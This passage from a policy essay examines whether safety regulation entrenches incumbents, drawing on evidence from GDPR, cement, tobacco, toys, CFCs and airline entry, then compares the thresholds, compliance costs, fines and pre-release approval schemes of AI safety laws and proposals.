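Google and Facebook account for the 17% rise in the first row. Without them, the index fell from 46 to 43. Sites that used Google's advertising platform and a competing one, then dropped one of the two, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook still lost customers, with the share of sites using Facebook falling from 49.8% to 45.0%, so they had a larger share of a smaller market. The study has no data on prices, so we can't tell whether they made more money.

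Consent doesn't seem to explain why large firms gained here. Earlier theorists had expected privacy laws to favor them because people would more readily give consent to a name they knew, but the index rose by 25 points both among sites that used a known consent tool and among sites that didn't. Johnson and colleagues suggest instead that sites preferred large vendors because they offered a better product or a lower legal risk. Legal risk is a route to market power that the previous section's examples left out. If a law makes customers answer for what their suppliers do, cautious customers may choose the supplier with the most lawyers, even if complying costs every supplier the same.

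By December the concentration index was back where it started. Part of the reason may be that regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have concluded that they had little to fear. Ordinary growth may also have contributed, since sites had been adding vendors at about 6% a year before the law. The study can't separate the two explanations because it has only one scan from before the deadline and no control group, as the GDPR also changed the behavior of many sites outside Europe. The immediate drop in vendor use is much easier to attribute to the law, since three quarters of it happened within a couple of days of the deadline. Advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still about 6% more concentrated at the end of the year. A review of the research, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), cites the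 17% rise and infers that small firms are "increasingly disadvantaged". That conclusion is too strong, because the effect had largely gone within seven months.

### Apps that nobody launched

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) report a far larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared from the store each quarter before the GDPR, and about 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it took effect. Roughly a third of all apps left in the quarters around that date, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

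The claim about departures is shaky. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had announced in December 2017 that apps must support recent versions of Android, and that it began its first large purge of outdated apps in 2018. Apple's store, which the GDPR also covered, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before. Janßen and colleagues had considered other changes in Google's policies, but not this one. They did find that apps requesting sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that requested none (29.7% against 15.6%). But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, and those removals could have produced the same pattern.

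The fall in new apps is more convincing because it happened on both stores. Each received about 200,000 new apps a quarter until mid-2017 and about half as many by late 2018. The Oxford researchers attribute some of Google's decline to better screening and search, which wouldn't explain Apple's. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. But the paper had not gone through peer review and has no proper control group. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, which is within the range of 37.7% to 50% for six distant countries such as Japan and India.

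The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of use, so their loss hardly mattered. The loss of new apps mattered more, because the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which of their ideas would succeed, so higher costs kept out good apps almost as often as bad ones.

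Janßen and colleagues estimate from this that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps. The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 17.5% if developers can predict success a little, and to about 13% if apps are much closer substitutes than the main estimate implies. They compare a loss of $28.74 per user per year with a privacy gain worth between $1.13 and $11.25. At 17.5%, the loss would be about $16. They put little weight on the dollar value of the loss and decline to judge the GDPR from their results alone.

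The study doesn't identify an incumbent that profited. When its model lets developers predict success a little, the upper limit on their combined profits falls from $11.7 billion to $4.9 billion. A rule that makes it harder for new firms to enter an industry can evidently also reduce the industry's profits.

### Cement plants and the price of getting in

The cement study comes closest to showing a moat. Cement is nearly the same whoever makes it, and expensive to move. Shipping a ton more than 500 miles cost about $26, when the cement sold for around $70. A plant therefore competes mainly with nearby plants, and one new plant in the area noticeably increases competition.

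*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) used data on American cement plants from 1980 to 1999. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments added new categories of pollutants, but the government took 12 years to issue final limits on them, so the cost of making cement hardly changed during that time. The amendments did require existing plants to get an operating permit, which the industry said cost $5 million to $10 million. A new plant also had to pass a separate environmental certification, which added another $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building it. That second cost was a barrier to entry even by Stigler's definition, because established plants never had to pay it.

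No one publishes the full cost of entering the cement business, so Ryan inferred it. He estimated what a new plant would earn in each kind of market, then worked out how high the cost of entry must have been for companies to build as rarely as they did. His data included 15 entries before 1990 and four afterward. He estimated that the average sunk cost of entry, the money a company can't recover if it leaves, rose 22%, from $183 million to $223 million.

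He then simulated a typical regional market with two established firms and two that might enter. With the higher entry cost, all four firms were active 40% less of the time. The price rose by $1.44 a ton, or about 2%. Buyers lost about $63 million in present value, while the larger established firm gained about $33 million, a 6% increase in its profits. That firm came out ahead as long as its permit cost less than $33 million, but a conventional cost estimate would have counted only the permit and shown a loss. Extended to the whole country, the combined loss to buyers and producers was at least $810 million. Ryan also gives an upper figure of $3.2 billion, but says it has little merit as a national estimate because it treats the industry as if it were starting from nothing.

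The estimated rise in entry costs is puzzlingly large, at least four times what industry sources said certification cost. Delay, legal uncertainty or chance might explain the difference, since the margin of error is wide enough to include the industry's figure. But the method also counts anything else that discouraged building after 1990 as a higher cost of entry. Cement prices had fallen by more than a third in real terms during the 1980s, which probably discouraged companies from building kilns, and Ryan's simulations assume that demand stays constant.

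The cement makers did not obviously want this result. Their trade association fought the emission standards in court, which is one reason that, as late as 2009, Ryan knew of no firm that had changed its production process because of the law. They seem to have profited from the law anyway. The study does not show that the law was a mistake, because Ryan left out the benefits of cleaner air, which were the law's purpose, and noted that a market producing less cement also produces less pollution.

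### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

The companies in the next three cases supported the rules that governed them. The evidence about their motives is better than in the cement case, but the evidence about what they gained is much weaker.

The US Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the country's cigarettes, had supported such a law for years. Its main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the act, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand.

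They had a point. Products on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on the market, but later ones needed the FDA's permission or a finding that they were substantially equivalent to an older product. The law also restricted advertising, which matters most to a brand trying to take customers from Marlboro. Johnson and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which advertising restrictions made cigarette markets more concentrated. Philip Morris also gained some certainty, because Congress barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright or requiring that they contain no nicotine.

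The public gained a regulator with power over what goes into cigarettes, bans on candy flavors and labels such as "light", and tighter limits on marketing to children. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022. The law can explain only part of that decline, because smoking had already been falling for decades, taxes rose and many smokers switched to e-cigarettes.

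The law was worth passing, but its rule on entry was badly designed. It was stricter on new products than on the cigarettes already killing people. When the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016, almost all of them were newer than the 2007 date and so needed a full application. The agency rejected applications covering millions of products, mostly from small companies, and the big tobacco companies now own several of the few brands it authorized. Philip Morris could hardly have planned this when it first supported regulation, around 2000. The rule hasn't been a very good moat either, since shops across the country sell disposable e-cigarettes from China that the FDA never authorized.

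### Mattel and the toy-testing law

In 2007 Mattel recalled around 20 million toys, some because of lead paint and most because of small magnets that children could swallow. The following year Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act almost unanimously. The act lowered the limit on lead and required makers of children's products to have them tested by approved laboratories. Mattel and the toy industry's trade association backed mandatory testing.

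The requirement applied to a carpenter selling wooden trains as well as to Mattel. If testing a toy design costs $2,000, a company that sells 100,000 of the toys pays two cents each, while a workshop that makes 100 pays $20 each, which may be more than the toy sells for. The act also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if regulators were satisfied that the company could not influence the results. They approved Mattel's laboratory in 2009, even though Mattel's recalls had helped bring about the law. Small makers that had recalled nothing still had to pay for outside testing.

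It's less clear that Mattel supported the law to get rid of small workshops. A workshop making 100 trains a year had no noticeable effect on Mattel's sales. After a year of recalls, parents had stopped trusting toys, which gave Mattel a more urgent reason to want a government-backed test.

Parents got toys with less lead in them, a real benefit because lead damages children's brains and scientists know of no safe level. The limit was sound, but the testing rule made too little allowance for the size of the maker. Regulators suspended much of the rule in early 2009, after small toymakers protested. In 2011 Congress told them to give relief to companies with sales of no more than $1 million a year, for products of which they made no more than 7,500 units. These companies still have to obey the limits and get outside tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint, but they can show compliance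 with many of the other rules more cheaply. The relief helped the smallest makers, but companies just over the cutoff got none.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

For decades, refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift upward and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, spent most of the next 12 years arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify further regulation. It cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely.

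In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and in 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. It had good commercial reasons. The original patents had expired long before, and CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many companies could make. The substitutes were harder to make and sold for several times as much, and DuPont was one of the few companies that could make them on a large scale. No customer would have paid the higher price while CFCs were legal, so a ban let DuPont replace a poor business with a much better one.

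It was also right. British scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1988 ground, aircraft and satellite measurements had linked the damage to chlorine from CFCs. None of that evidence depended on DuPont's word. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That figure is a model projection, but the harm avoided would be enormous even if it were ten times too high. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

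DuPont's interests were a poor guide to the merits of limiting CFCs. They led the company to oppose limits when limits were already a sensible precaution, then to support them once it had substitutes to sell, although the effect of CFCs on ozone had not changed. A critic in 1988 could have correctly argued that DuPont stood to profit from the rule, but that was not a reason to keep making CFCs.

The treaty also dealt with competitors it did not cover. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, gave poorer countries more time and, from 1990, provided a fund to help them switch. Eventually every country joined. Many of the replacement gases trap a great deal of heat, which few people worried about in 1987, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

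### The airline regulator that let nobody in

Unlike these laws, American airline regulation gave officials the job of deciding whether a market needed another competitor. From 1938, an airline that wanted to fly between states needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board saying that its service met "public convenience and necessity". Airlines already flying received theirs almost automatically. Townhall claims that the board approved no new trunk airline (a major long-distance carrier) in 40 years, which matches what Stigler wrote when the board was 33 years old. The board did license some smaller regional carriers, but between 1950 and 1974 it granted none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service.

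We know roughly what this cost passengers because the board had no power over flights within a single state. In the mid-1970s a ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco on one of California's own airlines cost less than half as much as a regulated flight of similar length from Boston to Washington. The established airlines could not compete on price, so they spent much of the extra money on more frequent flights, emptier planes and better meals, which left them less profit.

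Congress ended the board's control over entry in 1978 and closed it a few years later. A separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration, continued to regulate safety. New airlines still had to prove that they could fly safely, but they no longer had to prove that the country needed them. Fares fell in real terms and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling, so limiting the number of airlines had evidently not been what kept flying safe.

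### What carries over to AI

Fixed costs carry over to AI most directly, because a safety evaluation, like a lead test, costs about the same however widely the product sells. Customers' caution probably carries over too. If hospitals and banks are legally responsible for what their AI models do, they may well choose the largest developer for the same reason that websites kept Google.

Rules that require a permit to enter a market deserve the most suspicion. The cement and tobacco laws both set stricter requirements for newcomers than for incumbents, and in both cases the established products gained. An AI law would repeat this if it required approval for new models but let existing ones stay on sale. The airline case is a warning about a different kind of permit, which regulators grant only if they decide the market needs another firm. A regulator that judges only whether a model is safe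 has less room to protect incumbents, though it can still protect them by being slow.

Small AI developers could also be exempted, but the toy law's relief for tiny workshops was fair to them and did almost nothing for competition with the incumbent. An AI exemption for hobbyists would have the same limitation. The app study suggests a better reason to be generous to small firms, which is that if nobody can predict which newcomers will succeed, a rule that keeps out half of them loses good products along with bad ones. That reason applies more to the many companies building on AI models than to the few that can afford to train a frontier model.

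The comparison is weakest where products are easy to copy. Distance protected cement makers from rivals, but developers can distribute an open-weight model overseas at almost no cost. If the law cannot keep unauthorized e-cigarettes out of American shops, it will have a harder time keeping out a model file, which nobody has to pack or ship. The speed of replacement also differs. A cement kiln lasts for decades, so when a plant is never built, nearby plants face less competition for a long time. AI developers replace their models within months, so one of them could lose its place at the frontier after a half-year delay that would matter little to a cement company.

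AI differs most from these industries in the harm it could do. Mattel could recall its toys, and Congress could take three years to fix the testing rule without anything terrible happening in the meantime. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a rule that prevented a catastrophe might be worth having even if it cost buyers far more than the cement rules did. DuPont's case is the closest, because the damage was global and slow to reverse. But scientists with no stake in the business had measured the ozone hole by the time the world agreed to act, and nobody has yet made a comparable measurement for the worst harms that AI developers warn of.

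## Which developers AI safety laws cover, and what compliance costs

The toy-testing law held a carpenter to the same rules as Mattel until Congress amended it. Most AI safety laws have tried to spare smaller developers from the start by applying only above a coverage threshold, which is a set level of training compute, revenue or spending. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training compute.

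*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments now place roughly the same requirements on frontier developers, who must assess and reduce the dangers of their models and publish a safety framework explaining how they do so. Governments disagree much more about which developers the requirements should cover.

| Law or proposal | Developers covered | Main duties | Status |
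|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report on new models and serious incidents; above the revenue line, publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
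| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus an outside audit | Passed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Basic duties from 10²³ FLOP; heavier ones from 10²⁵ or if regulators designate the model | Documentation and a copyright policy; at the higher level, risk assessment, incident reports and security | Duties began in August 2025, fines a year later |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost, plus expensive modified versions | Safety protocol, audits, ability to shut the model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
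| Federal FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties at two higher levels of revenue and AI spending | Model and incident reports; then a safety framework and yearly audit; then continuous outside assessment | In a House committee, under revision |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending | Outside evaluation and regular reports | Proposal only |

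A Massachusetts bill copies California's two numerical thresholds, as did Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the transparency rules in New York and Illinois as substantially identical to California's.

The federal figures here are less settled. They come from the version of the FRONTIER Act that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, Trahan's office announced a rewrite on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, and it had not released the new text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade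 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Who falls below the line

A startup will not cross the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by accident, because the computing would cost roughly $140 million. That assumes it rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 40% of their theoretical speed, so that it needs about 70 million chip-hours. The EU's upper threshold is a tenth as high, so reaching it would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The EU also sets no minimum revenue. Its law is therefore the most likely of those in force to place heavy duties on a challenger. France's Mistral is probably an example, since outside estimates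 put Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, at about twice the EU's upper threshold.

As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. It listed about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Citing this count, CSIS concludes that California's thresholds would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably too few, because developers rarely disclose their training compute and Epoch can't estimate it for every model. Anthropic has no model among the three, yet it published a compliance framework for the California law in December 2025.

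Some strong models use far less training compute than the American threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3, which it trained for just over $5 million, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the EU's upper one. If cheap models like V3 are the main threat to an incumbent's prices, rules that apply only above these thresholds do not shield the incumbent from it.

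### What happens to a firm that crosses

Under California's law, a developer's revenue in one calendar year determines its duties in the next, so a growing company has some warning. A developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP but has less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. But the law's fines apply only to developers above that revenue threshold.

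The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A developer enters the lowest tier when it starts training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it has no revenue. It becomes a "large" frontier developer once it and its affiliates have, over 36 months, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It then has 90 days to publish a framework, hire an independent auditor and pay a fee to register with the Commerce Department. The top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. Developers in this tier must also retain a licensed assessor, who reports to the government at least every six months.

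Companies that already qualify when the bill becomes law would get a year to comply with the middle tier's rules, while those that qualify later would get 90 days. This resembles a much milder form of the favoritism toward established firms in the cement and tobacco laws, because newcomers can anticipate the threshold and have to meet the same standard. The EU also gave models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply, though developers will have retired most of them by then.

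Any sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. French companies cluster at 49 employees because many labor rules begin at 50. Suppose an AI company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe $10 million in compliance costs if it grew any larger, and keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It would need another $50 million in revenue to cover that cost. A company that is barely growing might choose to stay below the threshold, but one that doubles its revenue every year would add $50 million to its annual revenue in about seven weeks, so it would have little reason to hold back.

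### How thresholds age

As training gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more developers but misses more of the dangerous models. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10²⁶ FLOP, while better techniques produce the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as the Epoch estimate cited by Goldstein and Salib implies, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when California passed SB 53 in September 2025 would need only 10²⁵ by the end of 2027. A developer could then match the ability that worried legislators in 2025 without having any obligations under SB 53.

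When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. But the law he signed a year later also uses a compute threshold, and it adds a revenue test that exempts more developers from its main duties. CSIS notes that legislators considered letting the state's attorney general propose rules for smaller developers that posed a serious risk, then dropped the idea.

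Regulators have different powers to adjust which models the compute thresholds cover. The EU can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as risky enough for the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review its thresholds every two years, but allows it only to raise them. Raising them would exempt companies that use a lot of compute for fairly ordinary models, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover small models with dangerous abilities.

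Legislators have also tried to cover cheap models. An early version of New York's bill covered models that cost at least $5 million and were made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. CSIS thinks DeepSeek's R1 prompted this provision. The final law dropped it, and it would not have covered cheap models made in other ways. A Michigan bill would apply to a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer spent over $100 million on such models in the past year. This approach makes more sense because a cheap final training run often follows many expensive experiments. But it would also cover smaller developers than California's law does, which could hurt competition.

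### What compliance costs

There are very few published estimates of what a frontier developer would pay to comply. The largest figure in the American debate is an estimate of federal savings. Broadband Breakfast reports that the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which he expects from faster adoption of AI. Even if he is right, the estimate is almost no help in working out what it costs to write a safety framework.

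A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,400 a year maintaining it. High-risk AI includes software that screens job applicants, and it comes under a different part of the AI Act from frontier models. Testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon takes rarer specialists and probably costs much more.

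Suppose a frontier developer spends $10 million a year on compliance, enough for 25 specialists at $400,000 each. That is 2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and about 0.02% for one with $47 billion in revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the share could be about 60% for a company that only just reaches the middle tier, with average revenue of $17 million a year.

But a company that earns $17 million a year and spends $333 million on AI, the tier's minimum on average, relies on its investors' money. Compliance would cost it $10 million a year, or 3% of its AI spending, which would keep it out of the market only if its investors already expected barely to break even. The same $10 million is about 7% of the $140 million it costs to train a single model at 10²⁶ FLOP. Unlike the testing law in the earlier example, a cost of $10 million a year is far too small to keep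 out a company that hopes to earn billions.

Actual compliance costs may be much lower. xAI complies with California's law by publishing what Bullock calls a barebones framework, which describes its safety practices only in general terms. Illinois's law requires more, but developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power under the law to write detailed rules for audits. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by inconveniencing developers as little as possible. Lenient audits would make the law a poor safeguard as well as a poor barrier to entry. Complying with the FRONTIER Act would probably cost more, because the government would license the top tier's assessors and could revoke those licenses.

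Fines can also burden a small company more than a large one, depending on how a law sets them.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $47 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 0.2% to 0.6% | 0.002% to 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% to 4% | 3% |
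| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day (a full year shown) | 73% | 0.8% |

The state fines are too small to deter a leading developer. The federal fine could ruin a small one, and unlike California's, it applies to developers in the lowest tier, including those with no revenue. A court could impose less than the maximum, but a cautious startup might still hire a lawyer to make sure it complies. SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Fines that grow with a company's size are fairer to challengers and give the largest developers more reason to comply.

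These figures leave out the cost of delay. When leads last only a few months, losing 90 days could cost a developer far more than $10 million. The state laws and the ordinary duties in the FRONTIER Act let a company publish its report on the day it releases a model, but powers to block a release could cause delays.

### Whether the exemptions help challengers

In an August 2026 exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, and SB 1047, about which it was ambivalent, "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's threshold as too low. He added that the government testing Anthropic favors would be more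 rigorous for frontier models than for models behind the frontier.

He overstates the exemption in SB 53 by saying "completely", because a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has some duties even if it earns less than $500 million. The rest of his account of the laws is right, and the earlier example of an exempt challenger supports it, since only the incumbent lost money in that example. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a similar claim. Scott Franklin, one of its cosponsors, says in a statement on Capitol Releases that it focuses on a handful of companies.

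Niels Provos, a security engineer who had attacked Anthropic's own proposal a month earlier, objects that such a threshold protects the wrong companies. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) argues that a startup can experiment freely below the threshold but has to enter the regulated market once it becomes a credible threat. Like Il Foglio, he points out that Anthropic already bears the costs it wants to impose on others, and he adds that its $1 billion spending test could apply to a lab before it has any revenue. Anthropic also proposes that, as training gets cheaper, a test of what models can do should replace the compute threshold. Provos expects that change to bring more companies under the rules.

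Amodei and Provos mostly describe different developers. Amodei's argument fits Cohere, which reportedly ended 2025 with annual recurring revenue of about $240 million, less than half of California's threshold. Cohere competes with the incumbents for business customers, so exempting it puts them at a disadvantage, unlike exempting hobbyists. Amodei's argument also fits startups that adapt an existing open model, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5.

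xAI is the clearest example of the challenger Provos has in mind. It was founded in 2023 and had trained models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. California's law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, and xAI had merged with the social network X, so it was very unlikely to stay below the revenue threshold. The law therefore covered a well-funded challenger just as it reached the frontier. But it required little more than the barebones framework, and xAI continued to release models.

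Provos's point about labs without revenue applies to only some of the rules. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. Anthropic's proposal would cover it if it trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. In California, the main duties would not apply to it however much it spent. The June draft of the federal legislation also exempted such labs from its main requirements, which applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as ArcaMax reported. The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap by requiring reports from every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it requires audits only of those that also earn more than $50 million over three years.

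There is a good safety reason to count spending, because a model can be dangerous before anyone pays to use it, and a lab with no customers can still lose control of a model or let someone steal it. If a law used revenue alone, a company could delay its safety duties by delaying sales. But a spending test also covers challengers that a revenue test would miss, so Anthropic has to defend this part of its proposal by arguing that the risk justifies the cost, rather than by saying that it exempts small competitors.

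Anthropic has raised the revenue threshold it proposes for AI safety laws, which favors smaller developers. In July 2025 it suggested around $100 million as an example, and it now proposes $500 million. Its own revenue has grown far beyond both figures in the meantime, so the change would add no duties for Anthropic and would exempt more of its competitors. This is modest evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to burden as many competitors as possible.

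Provos concedes that the financial tests may exempt the makers of GLM and Kimi, two Chinese open-weight models. He lists GLM 5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Fable 5 at $50. Given that gap, a 2% compliance cost would barely affect customers' choices even if the law applied to GLM. His argument is strongest against requirements that could keep a cheap model off the market.

### What reaches the firms that build on these models

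Most AI startups pay a larger developer for access to a frontier model and build a product on it, rather than training their own. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that startups dispute that revenue exemptions free them from compliance burdens, and suggests judging laws by what companies actually experience.

A developer might pass its compliance costs on to customers, but the price increases would be tiny. If a company with $47 billion in revenue spread $10 million across its customers in proportion to their spending, a startup that spends $1 million a year on model access would pay about $200 more. If the supplier had $500 million in revenue, the startup would pay $20,000 more, but the smaller supplier could not easily charge that while competing with the larger one.

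Paperwork and contract terms are a more serious worry. A developer that has to control how people use its model may ask customers for more information or forbid some uses. CSIS says SB 1047 would have required both developers and the companies that rent computing power to them to know their customers and keep some control over modified versions of their models. SB 53 drops this approach and places its duties only on frontier developers. The EU requires developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models, which may save those companies some work.

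Many of the rules that startups complain about are not frontier safety laws. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 out of 1,134 bills, and only a couple of that year's laws dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Frazier's examples of poorly supported rules include proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots regularly remind users that they are talking to an AI. Such a rule can apply to a company with ten employees. At a Washington panel in December, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, warned that inconsistent state rules could be especially expensive for smaller businesses and might drive some services out of some states. But the conflicting laws Schruers cited were about online safety and age verification, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His complaint may be fair, but it is not a reason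 to oppose a law that covers only a few developers.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act may cover small companies that only modify other developers' models. It counts the compute from a model's original training together with that of later modifications. If a startup slightly adapts an open-weight model that someone else trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it is not entirely clear whether the startup has trained a frontier model itself. If it has, it would have to file reports and could face fines of up to $1 million a day, because the lowest tier applies regardless of revenue. Congress could avoid this by adding a sentence like the rule in the EU's guidelines, which treat a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

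## Government approval before release, and its effect on open-weight models

An approval rule goes further than the state disclosure laws because it bars a developer from releasing its model, or in stricter versions from training or using it, until an authority approves. This gives a government a real chance to stop a dangerous model. It also lets officials control when a challenger may start to compete.

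In 2023, Altman outlined a licensing scheme to the Senate. A new agency would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. It would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would audit the developers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for approving frontier models, describes the procedure in much more detail. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a looser scheme, and Amodei asked for stronger powers in November.

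| Proposal | What the government controls | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | A license for work above a capability level | Independent auditors |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Permission to train, then permission to release | The developer, with the regulator checking |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Power to act against a release if something specific has gone wrong | The developer, then an independent evaluator |
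| Amodei, November 2026 | Power to block release, training and internal use | Government agencies or organizations they license |

### From application to withdrawal

*Certified Safe* bases its approval scheme on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A startup planning to train a model with enough computing power to come under the scheme must first tell the regulator about the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects, and prove that it has taken agreed security measures. While the startup trains the model under supervision, the regulator lists the requirements for a legal release and the startup plans an experiment for each one. After training, the startup runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If they satisfy every requirement, the regulator issues a document setting out how the startup may release the model and what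 it must keep doing afterward.

The startup therefore needs permission twice, and between the two approvals it has to negotiate the tests its model must pass. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them are both major challenges. It also warns that a compute threshold may also cover safe models, whose developers would then go through the process unnecessarily.

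Anthropic's June framework would apply above the thresholds in the previous section. A developer would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then get the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its risk report, and publish a review. A government agency could intervene if the developer hadn't completed the required reports or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the result, or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

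The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already on sale. Anthropic suggests several limits on these powers. The agency might have to sue rather than act directly, or its emergency orders might lapse unless a court upheld them. Developers could appeal through a fast-track court process, and the agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

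This is closer to a veto than to a license. A developer whose paperwork was complete and whose evaluator found no serious danger could release its model without waiting for government approval. Amodei's November principles are stricter. Stanton (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* as saying that the government should also be able to block the training and internal use of frontier models, through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Under such a rule, a company could lose its investment in a model before it had anything to sell.

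### What delay and doubt cost

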